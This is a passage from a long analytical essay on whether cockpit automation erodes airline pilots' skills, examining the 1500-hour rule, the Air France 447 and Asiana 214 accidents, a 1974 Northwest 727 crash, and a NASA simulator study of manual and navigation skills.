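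Defenders of the rule have a reasonable argument that does not depend on the Colgan crew. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2026) says regional airlines used to hire pilots with as few as 250 hours, and its president, Jason Ambrosi, says passengers do not deserve "on-the-job training in an airliner". Working as an instructor gives pilots practice in making decisions and correcting other people's mistakes, even if it teaches them little about airliners. ALPA also credits the rule with transforming airline safety. US passenger airlines did go almost 16 years after Colgan without another crash on that scale, until an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025. But the 2010 law also called for better stall training, a database of pilots' records and new rest rules, so the hours requirement cannot account for all of the improvement, some of which might have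 happened without any of these measures.

Regional airlines would rather have structured training count in place of flight hours. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own programme qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots can. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the Regional Airline Association argued that this would be safer than simply accumulating hours. The FAA refused. The rule was still in force in July 2026, when Cowley (2026) described it as strict but very effective in *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?*. Many airlines outside the United States hire cadets with only a few hundred hours.

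## Air France 447: lost airspeed readings and a stall from cruise in 2009

On June 1, 2009, less than four months after the Colgan crash, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. William Langewiesche's Vanity Fair article was about this accident, which remains a common example in arguments that automation has eroded pilots' ability to fly.

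The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, which recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash. The recordings show poor hand-flying in the first seconds, but the crew's failure to recognise the stall contributed more to the crash. A crew in 1974 made much the same mistake in an aircraft with far less automation.

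### Why the airspeed readings failed

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Moving air raises the pressure inside the tube (the total pressure) above that of the surrounding air (the static pressure), and the instruments work out the airspeed from the difference:

dynamic pressure = total pressure − static pressure

The A330 has three of these probes, with heaters to keep them clear. But at high altitude, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure inside then drops towards that of the outside air and the indicated speed falls sharply, usually for only a minute or two. The BEA thinks this probably happened to flight 447. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

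The autopilot needs at least two speed sources that agree. Without them, it disconnected, and so did the autothrottle a few seconds later. The flight control computers also changed their control law, the rules by which they turn sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In "normal law", the computers keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In "alternate law", which now applied, the pilots lost this protection and had only an audible stall warning. The stick also controlled roll more directly than the pilots were used to.

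### From cruise to the sea

The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at 35,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft began to roll to the right. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its stops. He also pulled back, raising the nose to 11° in ten seconds, compared with about 2.5° in normal cruise. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly.

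The other co-pilot soon announced that they had lost the speed readings and were in alternate law. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds and showed 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back on the stick again. About 15 seconds later, all three speed displays were working and consistent, so the original fault had cleared. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

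When the captain returned, just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute. The wing was meeting the air at an angle of more than 40°. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The nose was still 16° above the horizon when the recording ended.

### The three pilots and their training

The BEA gives the pilots' experience as follows:

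| Pilot | Age | Flight hours | Hours on type | Landings in previous six months | Commercial licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captain | 58 | 10,988 | 1,747 | 18 | 1977 |
| Co-pilot, left seat (monitoring) | 37 | 6,547 | 4,479 | 9 | 1993 |
| Co-pilot, right seat (flying) | 32 | 2,936 | 807 | 16 | 2001 |

The pilots' careers seem to fit the idea of generational deskilling. The captain had flown many light twins, then the Caravelle, an early jet, and the A300, before he qualified on the highly automated A320 in 1997. Both co-pilots went straight onto the A320 when they joined Air France, and then onto the A340 and A330. Still, the co-pilots' experience was not limited to automated airliners, since both had earned their licences before they reached an airliner, and the pilot flying was also a qualified glider pilot.

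All three pilots had limited recent practice, as long-haul pilots generally do. Over the previous six months they had averaged one landing for every 19 to 23 hours of flight. The left-seat co-pilot, who also worked at the airline's operations centre, had flown the outbound flight to Rio partly to keep his qualification current.

The clearest gap is in training for this particular emergency. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous 15 months, the pilot flying as recently as February 2009. But the exercise was set in the climb just after takeoff, the simulated aircraft stayed in normal law, and no alarms went off. The airline and Airbus said they had chosen this scenario because a crew has the least room for error near the ground. The BEA found no other unreliable-airspeed training for the three on an A330 or A340 simulator.

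The captain's record lists two exercises at cruising altitude: a stall at 33,000 feet in an A300 simulator, and a 1997 session that included both unreliable airspeed and a study of flight at 35,000 feet. The co-pilots' records list no exercises at that altitude. Because the autopilot normally flies the cruise, they would also have had little chance to learn to hand-fly at that altitude on the job.

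This is close to never-skilling, although the missing skill was a narrow one. The skill could still be taught on an automated aircraft. The captain's 1997 session was part of a course on the A320, the type on which the co-pilots started. He took that course at Air Inter, which merged with Air France that year. The Air France courses that the co-pilots took in 1998 and 2004 left out unreliable airspeed, so the captain and his co-pilots differed at least partly because of the syllabus.

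### Handling the aircraft and recognising the stall

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft needed very little flying. The BEA simulated the flight with no input on the stick and found that the aircraft would have slowly rolled further, but its altitude and pitch would have changed little. The turbulence was light. The pilot flying needed only to level the wings gently and leave the pitch alone.

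According to *Sustained Stall*, Lacagnina's (2012) account of the findings for Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators attributed the pilot's first reaction to surprise but did not think surprise could explain why he kept pulling back. Clumsiness does not seem a full explanation either. About 44 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he had the roll under control and had brought the nose down to about 6°. His handling was improving when the continuous stall warning began, and he responded by pulling back. At that point he had probably misunderstood what was happening.

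The crew had noticed within seconds that the speeds were wrong, but neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. In that procedure, pilots turn off the automation, set a known nose angle and thrust, and only then look for the fault. This works because an aircraft at a given weight and altitude settles at a predictable speed for each combination of nose angle and thrust. Knowing this well enough to use it under pressure is a cognitive flying skill, which NASA researchers later tested by giving experienced pilots false airspeed readings in a simulator.

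The cockpit screen that lists faults showed a series of messages about systems that had stopped working, but none about unreliable speed readings. The investigators thought the pilots might have believed they had a more complicated problem than a loss of airspeed readings.

They may also have thought they were going too fast. Lacagnina recounts that the pilot flying later cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which makes sense only if an aircraft is flying too fast. The BEA notes that pilots are taught that overspeed is a serious danger, although drag makes it very hard for a modern airliner to exceed the speeds its manufacturer has shown to be safe. Alternatively, he may have been responding as pilots practised for stalls at low altitude, by adding full thrust and keeping the nose up, much as in Colgan's training. At 37,500 feet, the aircraft could recover only by descending.

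### Coordination between the pilots

The pilot monitoring understood more of the situation than his colleague. He recognised the climb and the change of control law, and he had flown more than five times as many hours on that type of aircraft. But the captain had only implied that the less experienced co-pilot would replace him, and had added nothing to the co-pilots' handover briefing. The rules did not require specific training in teamwork for two co-pilots flying without their captain.

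About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring announced that he was taking control and pressed the button that gave his stick priority. The pilot flying almost immediately took priority back without saying anything. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time. We can't know whether the pilot monitoring would have recovered the aircraft, since he never mentioned a stall either.

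The captain's failure to identify the stall is weak evidence that pilots with older training would have done no better. When he entered the cockpit, the aircraft was already well into its fall, alarms were sounding, and his two colleagues told him they had lost control. The investigators doubted that anyone but a very determined crew who understood the situation well could still have saved the aircraft.

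### A warning that stopped in the stall

The A330's computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need a reasonable airflow to work. This is meant to prevent false alarms. On flight 447, the aircraft was falling so steeply that the measured speeds dropped below that limit, and the stall warning stopped just as the captain came back. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, but this made the speeds valid again and restarted the warning.

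This could have misled even a skilled pilot. But it does not explain the crew's earlier failure, because the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped.

The flight director may have done more harm in that first minute. Its cues disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and returned automatically whenever two of them matched. The BEA calculated that for ten seconds during the initial climb, the cues directed the pilots to climb at 6,000 feet per minute. From just before the continuous stall warning until shortly before the captain returned, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Under the unreliable-airspeed procedure, the crew would have switched them off.

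If the pilot flying was following these cues, he was depending on automation, but on a display that pilots are supposed to follow on most flights. The recordings cannot show whether he was looking at it.

### How other crews fared

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases, at five airlines, in which A330s or closely related A340s also lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but none of the aircraft left its safe range of speeds and angles. Some crews deliberately descended, one by 3,500 feet, but otherwise they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447.

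These crews could evidently hand-fly well enough at high altitude in alternate law, at least for a few minutes, but they were much worse at working out what was wrong. Four did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had carried out the procedure for it. The BEA also looked at reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events, many of whom had been inclined to disbelieve the stall warning. They had some reason to doubt it, because the warning went off in nine of the 13 cases, and in eight of those turbulence could account for it without any marked control input from the pilots.

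A TAM flight in November 2003 was the most similar to the Air France accident. The BEA left it out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew, but the recorded data show that both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose by 8° and the stall warning sounded. The pilots then pushed forward hard. The ride was violent, but the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. As with the two Colgan flights, the outcome depended on how the pilots responded to the warning.

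Counting the TAM flight and the accident itself, one in 15 of these takeovers ended in a crash. The BEA left out events for which it had too little information and was reviewing them only because of the crash, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often crews fail. Its review also doesn't compare the pilots by age or training. But it is evidence against the idea that pilots of highly automated airliners were generally helpless when the autopilot disconnected. Most of the pilots in the review shared a weakness in diagnosing the problem.

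### The same mistake in a Boeing 727

Pilots made that mistake well before the glass cockpit. On December 1, 1974, a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 left New York for Buffalo with only its three crew members aboard. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) found that they had taken off with the pitot heaters off. The flight engineer had skipped a checklist item, and the first officer seems to have mixed up two sets of switches, turning the engine anti-ice on and the probe heat off.

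At about 16,000 feet, ice sealed the probes completely and trapped the air inside them. As the aircraft climbed, the total pressure in the probes stayed fixed while the static pressure fell. The difference between them grew, so the indicated speed rose, whereas the ice crystals on flight 447 had made it fall. The crew raised the nose to slow down, but this made the aircraft climb faster, which pushed the indicated speed up further while the real speed fell.

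The flight engineer put the remarkable climb down to the aircraft being light. At 23,000 feet an overspeed horn sounded, and the captain told the first officer to pull back and let the aircraft climb. Within ten seconds the stick shaker activated. The recorded speed was 412 knots, but Boeing later calculated that the actual speed was about 165. The first officer took the shaking for Mach buffet, a vibration that occurs when an aircraft flies too fast, and the captain ordered, "Pull it up." The 727 stalled at 24,800 feet and hit the ground 83 seconds later. The crew were still pulling back even after they reported by radio that they were in a stall.

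Both Northwest pilots were in their thirties. The captain had about 7,400 flight hours, while the first officer had only 46 as a 727 co-pilot. Glass cockpits cannot have eroded either man's skills or kept him from acquiring them. The nose was about 30° above the horizon, some 25° higher than in a normal climb, and the NTSB thought the pilots should have realized from this that the speed reading was impossible. Northwest's training stressed flying by attitude (the angle of the nose and wings), but they relied on the airspeed indicators.

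The Northwest crew had a better excuse for pulling up than the Air France crew. Both of their airspeed indicators agreed, and an overspeed alarm was sounding. On flight 447, the false readings were low, most of them lasted less than a minute, and no overspeed alarm sounded. The 1974 accident shows that pilots can make this mistake without automation, but one accident does not show that they made it as often before automation as they did afterwards.

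The NTSB also reviewed earlier incidents in which ice had probably blocked an aircraft's air pressure sensors. The crews all went back to flying by attitude until they could clear the ice or stop relying on instruments. But some who understood how airspeed is measured did not work out what a blockage would do, and they often blamed a rising speed on strange weather. More than 30 years later, the BEA found much the same pattern, with most crews keeping control of the aircraft without understanding the fault. This similarity is probably better evidence against a generational decline than the comparison of the two crashes, although neither agency had a representative sample and the NTSB did not say how many incidents it reviewed.

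### The trials of Air France and Airbus

Air France and Airbus went on trial for involuntary manslaughter in 2022. A lower court acquitted both in 2023, finding that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they then appealed the acquittals. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions may not be final.

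The court's words do not mean that the pilots flew well. The defendants were the two companies, and the court had to decide who bore criminal responsibility for the deaths. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions, and that the companies could have avoided the crash if they had fully grasped how serious the failure was. Neither point contradicts the fact that the pilot flying stalled the aircraft.

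The companies had plenty of warning about the probes. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents in cruise to Airbus, nine of them in 2008, that it could attribute to blocked probes. Air Caraïbes decided to replace the probes on all its A330s. Airbus kept the problem classified as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic". Two months before the accident, the European regulator decided not to make new probes mandatory.

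The "major" rating, and so the safety case for the aircraft, depended on airlines training their pilots in the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Air France had practised it with its co-pilots only for the period just after takeoff. Lawyers for the victims' families argued that the companies knew about the probes and that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. They therefore agreed that the crew lacked a skill, but blamed the companies for it. Regulators have since expanded training in recovering from upsets like this one.

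## Asiana 214: a visual approach with no speed control in 2013

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 from Seoul hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Nothing was wrong with the Boeing 777, the weather was clear, and winds were light. The three pilots in the cockpit had reliable airspeed readings, unlike those on Air France 447. But for over a minute neither the pilots nor the autothrottle controlled the speed, which fell to 34 knots below the speed they had selected. Three of the 307 people aboard died and 49 had serious injuries. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), two of the dead had not fastened their seat belts and would probably have survived if they had.

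Many people in aviation saw the crash as proof that airline pilots can no longer fly. It is also the best example of a rival explanation, that the pilots misunderstood what the automation would do.

### Two experienced captains

The pilot flying was a 45-year-old captain converting to the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flight hours, about 33 of them in the 777. Asiana had hired him in 1994 with no flying experience and trained him at a school in Florida. He later captained the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. The pilot monitoring, a 49-year-old captain, had flown for the South Korean air force and had 12,307 hours, 3,208 of them in the 777. This was his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer, also a former air force pilot, watched from the seat behind them.

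On all his earlier approaches in a real 777, the captain flying the plane had followed a radio beam down to the runway. San Francisco's beam was out of service, so he had to judge the descent himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash* reports that he was "very concerned" about this but felt he could not admit it, because other Asiana pilots had managed without the beam.

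### How the crew lost speed control

James Albright, who writes about flying safety, reproduces much of the NTSB's reconstruction. About 14 miles from the runway, the aircraft was close to the standard 3° descent path. A controller then told the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles out. When the captain set the lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the aircraft drifted above the path. He steepened the descent but eased it too early. The crew could have checked their height with a rule of thumb, 300 feet for every mile to go, and seen that they were still several hundred feet too high.

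Five miles from the runway, the plane was about 400 feet above the correct path. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later flew the approach from that point in a simulator and could not get the aircraft settled by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed. When they started at the same speed but on the correct path, they succeeded consistently.

The captain then lost automatic speed control in four steps:

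1. He set 3,000 feet on the autopilot panel. This was the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing, and setting it was normal.
2. At about 1,550 feet, less than a minute later, he selected a mode called "flight level change", expecting it to cut the thrust and speed up the descent. But this mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude is on the panel, which was now above them. The thrust levers moved forward and the nose began to rise.
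3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Because he had overridden the autothrottle, it switched to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD its motors are off, so the levers stay wherever the pilot leaves them.

None of the three pilots noticed when the word HOLD appeared at the top of both main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds.

The 777 normally has a safeguard against low speed. If the aircraft gets too slow while the autothrottle is armed but not engaged, the autothrottle engages automatically and adds power, but it did not do so from HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member at the time, later explained in an article for Informa Markets that pilots kept this protection if they disconnected the autothrottle with its normal switch, but not if they left it connected in HOLD.

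The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding the selected speed of 137 knots, but the instructor turned off only the captain's flight director.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
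| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | Captain disconnects the autopilot, then moves the thrust levers to idle |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | Aircraft still too high, descending at 1,500 feet per minute |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed correct and height nearly correct, but thrust still at idle |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights show the aircraft is far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Caution alert sounds |
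| 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Stick shaker is active; speed reaches its lowest point |

The aircraft was at the correct speed at 500 feet, but only momentarily, because it was still slowing. The captain then raised the nose to avoid sinking below the path, which slowed the aircraft further.

Asiana's rules required a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) at 500 feet, because the thrust was wrong and the aircraft was descending too fast. The crew continued, which is common, since crews continue about 97% of such approaches to a landing. NTSB tests indicated that the aircraft would probably have avoided the ground if the crew had begun a go-around 11 seconds before impact. They began it about four seconds later than that, partly because each captain thought the other was responsible for ordering it.

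### A common misunderstanding

The captain told investigators he believed the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, even if he had briefly moved the levers himself. He thought it resembled a protection on the A320, which he had flown until that year. In the simulator, an instructor had shown him the 777's wake-up feature, which "astonished" him, but had not shown him the situation in which it would fail.

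His instructors were confused too. One instructor captain wrongly predicted that the autothrottle would keep controlling speed after a pilot pulled the levers back. Another said he had learned about the exception only after the accident. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 did not know about it until Boeing updated the manual in 2012. Pilots at other airlines also misunderstood the exception. Sumwalt asked the head of 777 training at a large US airline how well pilots had understood it before the crash, and was told "not well understood at all". Four years after the crash, he asked a United captain in a 777 cockpit about the exception, and the captain got it wrong.

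A ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to engage automatically three times in flight, and said he warned his students, including the Asiana captain. The captain apparently received the warning and may have forgotten it, since knowledge of the automation can fade like any other, or may never have taken it in. But the instructor called the behavior an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the autothrottle to work that way, and Asiana never put the warning in its manuals.

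Boeing designed HOLD to let pilots adjust the thrust without switching the autothrottle off. According to Aviation Week, Boeing had considered adding a wake-up function but worried about changing modes without the pilots' approval and having two systems control speed at once. Boeing said its manuals had covered HOLD for 15 years, but the NTSB judged the description inadequate.

The strongest evidence for a misunderstanding comes from an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777. In 2010 he was testing the Boeing 787, which had essentially the same autothrottle, and he too expected it to add thrust on its own. His mistake can hardly have come from weak flying skills. But he noticed that the speed was falling, and deliberately let it fall further to see what would happen. Although he had more time and height than the Asiana crew and was looking for problems, his flight shows that a pilot with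 the same false belief can still catch the problem by watching the speed.

### Lack of practice

The misunderstanding also can't explain why the aircraft was 400 feet too high five miles from the runway, before the captain selected the mode that led to the crash. Judging a descent without a radio beam is a cognitive flying skill, and Asiana gave its pilots little chance to practise it.

Asiana's written policy allowed some manual flight, but its chief 777 pilot said crews normally left the autopilot on until they were below 1,000 feet. In Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox recalls a simulator instructor calling manual flying a "big scare for everybody". Pilots feared that the airline would record their mistakes and criticise them. Nearly 20% of Asiana's 777 landings were automatic, whereas Sumwalt's former airline used automatic landings only in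 poor visibility.

William Bramble, who led the human-performance side of the investigation with Cox, thought the lack of practice mattered. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes him as saying that the mental parts of this skill "can atrophy from lack of practice" when pilots rely on a precise guidance system. The captain also never trimmed the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot, though trimming would have relieved the force on the controls. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, so he was less likely to feel the extra pull he needed as the aircraft slowed. Bramble suggested that not trimming might be a habit from the A320, on which the captain had not trimmed by hand.

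"Atrophy" implies that the captain once had the skill, but the evidence fits never-skilling, meaning that he never learned it, about as well. His simulator sessions had used a standard circuit with the autopilot on until about three miles from the runway, which is very different from a long, fast, straight approach. Of the pilots in the three accidents, he also had the career closest to the kind people worry about, because he started with no experience and spent almost all of his career at one airline that favoured automation. But the instructor and the relief first officer came from the air force, and they did not notice the loss of speed control either. Three pilots are too few to tell us much about the effect of early training.

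The two explanations, poor flying and misunderstood automation, are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest. The captain controlled the descent poorly, which left him rushed, and he chose the wrong autopilot mode. He then had a reason not to check the speed, because he held a false belief about the autothrottle. He failed to notice that the speed was too low for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor failed to notice for at least 17. The captain probably would not have needed that mode if he had flown the descent better. Even after choosing it, he would probably have added thrust if he had understood how it worked.

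Neither explanation fully accounts for the poor monitoring. Colgan's crew near Buffalo also missed a falling speed, and their aircraft had no autothrottle to rely on. The Asiana pilots were busy and tired, and it was the middle of the night for them. In Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, the investigator argues that the crew needed only to set normal approach thrust at 500 feet to land safely, whatever the autothrottle was doing.

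### Was the airline's culture the root cause?

Albright blames a culture at Korean airlines in which junior pilots hesitate to correct senior ones, and pilots have little background in visual approaches and do not understand the finer points of their aircraft's automation. He quotes an American instructor who spent five years at Asiana and Korean Air and found that visual approaches frightened many of their pilots. He rejects the idea that the crew relied too much on automation.

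The argument about deference does not fit this crew well. Albright thinks the instructor was reluctant to correct the captain flying the plane, who had joined the airline two years before the instructor did. But Bramble found that the captain was unusually deferential to the instructor, and KQED reports that this may have made him reluctant to begin a go-around. The relief first officer, the most junior pilot in the cockpit, warned three times that they were descending too fast. The American instructor makes sweeping claims about Korean education and character that investigators did not test.

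Albright's argument about visual approaches is stronger, but automation may still be partly to blame. Asiana could discourage manual flight only because the autopilot could do the flying. Even the American instructor calls the lack of real flying time a worldwide problem caused by automation. He also found that cadets trained abroad were generally better than former military pilots, some of whom had flown fighters but were poor at flying airliners by hand. His evidence is anecdotal, but if he is right, starting out at an airline was not the main problem.

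### The NTSB's findings and the redesign

The NTSB put the crew's mismanaged descent first in its probable cause. It then listed the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed, and their late go-around. There were five contributing factors:

- the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately
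- the crew's nonstandard communication about those systems
- the captain's inadequate training in visual approaches
- the instructor's inadequate supervision
- fatigue

Boeing and Asiana each accepted only part of this. Boeing considered the accident solely the crew's fault, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing's Automation Eyed in Asiana Crash Investigation* (2014). Asiana admitted that its pilots were at fault but also blamed the autothrottle's logic and an inadequate warning, according to AIN (2014). People within the NTSB also described the captain differently. The investigators' presentation, *Operational Factors*, said he was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills", while Sumwalt says in Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* that the pilots' errors "were not because of incompetency". Both can be right, since a competent pilot can lack practice in one kind of approach.

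The NTSB told Asiana to change its automation policy to allow more manual flight, both in training and on ordinary flights. It wanted pilots to start hand-flying before the last 1,000 feet, so that they would have to manage the descent as well as the landing. It judged that with more manual flying in training, the captain would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. That judgement was not tested, and hand-flying with the autothrottle on would not have taught him to manage thrust. Asiana has since added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

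The NTSB also asked the FAA to require better training on the 777's autothrottle, review how the aircraft controls speed, and develop low-speed alerts suited to landing. Sumwalt wanted to recommend that Boeing redesign the wake-up feature too, but he lost the vote three to one. The NTSB had found that a working wake-up would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the crash.

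Boeing later made the change anyway, so the autothrottle now reactivates from HOLD. This protects crews who misunderstand the system but does not teach them to manage a descent. The software update prompted by the accident also introduced a fault in which the autothrottle could fail to disconnect after a pilot pushed the levers forward. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) links this fault to a loss of speed during a go-around and requires airlines to install a corrected version within 36 months.

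## The NASA test of pilots' manual and cognitive skills

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured how well airline pilots fly with the automation off, which accident investigators can rarely do. They put 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skill, but they made more frequent and more serious errors when they had to navigate or make sense of faulty instruments without the computers' help.

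### The pilots and their tasks

The seven captains and nine first officers flew the 747-400 for US carriers. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the previous year. About 73% of their hours were in aircraft with a flight management computer, which leaves an average of roughly 4,800 hours in aircraft without one, more than the Colgan captain's total flight time.

Each pilot took part in two sessions totaling about five hours and did all the flying. A working 747 pilot sat alongside and carried out any task the participant delegated, but did not give advice or point out problems as a real colleague would. Most participants had never flown to Memphis, the airport used in the test, so they could not rely on knowing the area.

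To test hand-flying skill, the researchers varied how much help the pilots had:

- With full automation, the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle followed the programmed route.
- With the flight director, pilots moved the controls by hand to follow its cues, and the autothrottle stayed on.
- On raw data, pilots also had to move the thrust levers themselves.

The flight management computer held the route throughout these flights, so the pilots did not have to navigate. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is a go-around along a published path. They used the autopilot only on the arrival. In separate tests, the researchers took away the flight management computer and introduced instrument failures.

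About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for broader thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, or 3 for anything unrelated to the flight.

### Flying by hand

The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went far enough off course to push the course needle to its limit. The two hand-flown conditions compare as follows:

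| Phase | Target | Errors with flight director | Errors on raw data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | Course | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival | Speed | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival | Altitude | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach | Radio beams to the runway | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Approach | Speed | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach | Altitude | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach | Course | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
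| Missed approach | Speed | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach | Altitude | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

In total, the pilots missed 34 of 336 targets on raw data and 19 of 336 with the flight director. Two-thirds of that gap comes from speed control in the missed approach, where pilots made errors 38% of the time on raw data and 6% with the flight director. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two conditions. Casner and colleagues reverse this difference in their text, but the counts in their table show that raw data was harder. In a missed approach, the pilot has to add power, climb, reconfigure the aircraft and follow a new path in quick succession.

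Elsewhere in the test, the pilots coped well. When they drifted off the radio beams on the approach, they quickly noticed and went around, which the Asiana crew at San Francisco failed to do in time.

The speed errors on the arrival may have come more from the autothrottle than from hand-flying. Pilots missed 11 of 48 speeds when they flew by hand with the autothrottle on, compared with four of 48 with full automation. The difference was not statistically significant, but Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with using the autothrottle without the autopilot, or with the pilots' understanding of it in that mode. The Asiana pilots had misunderstood the autothrottle on another Boeing. On raw data the pilots made fewer speed errors on the arrival, but larger ones, averaging 42 knots instead of 15.

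The pilots had kept these skills without much practice. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to stay sharp, but only two said they did so with both off. Those who practised more did not do measurably better, but this is weak evidence that practice makes no difference, because two pilots are too few to show whether practising with both off helps.

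Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as having some "rustiness" and recommend more raw-data flying. The study's error limits were too wide to detect small losses of precision. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports that automation erodes fine control, and Gillen found in *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their licence.

### Navigating without the computer

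In the next test, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer and its map, using radio beacons on the ground called VORs. A pilot tunes in a beacon, sets a course and follows a needle, then must set up the next leg on reaching the beacon.

| Navigation task | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Hold assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
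| Fly assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to use the radios, and they held their speeds perfectly. Their errors came from not going back to the chart, losing track of where they were, or not working out what had to happen next. Four pilots read a descent aloud from the chart and then failed to descend. The altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet.

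The missed approach point is where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. The four pilots who failed to set the final approach course passed at least two nautical miles east of the missed approach point, and another three announced it at least three nautical miles too early or too late. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude for the approach and could have hit the ground on a real flight in cloud.

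These errors resemble the loss of skill that Aeronautica Civil suspected in the crew near Cali, who searched the computer for a beacon they had already passed. All 16 NASA participants said they had received considerable training with VORs early in their careers, but none now practised navigating that way, even occasionally.

### Three hidden instrument failures

The researchers then introduced three instrument failures and, without telling the pilots, disabled the system that would normally alert them. In the first two, only the participant's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

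| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed or set off the stall warning | Identified the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

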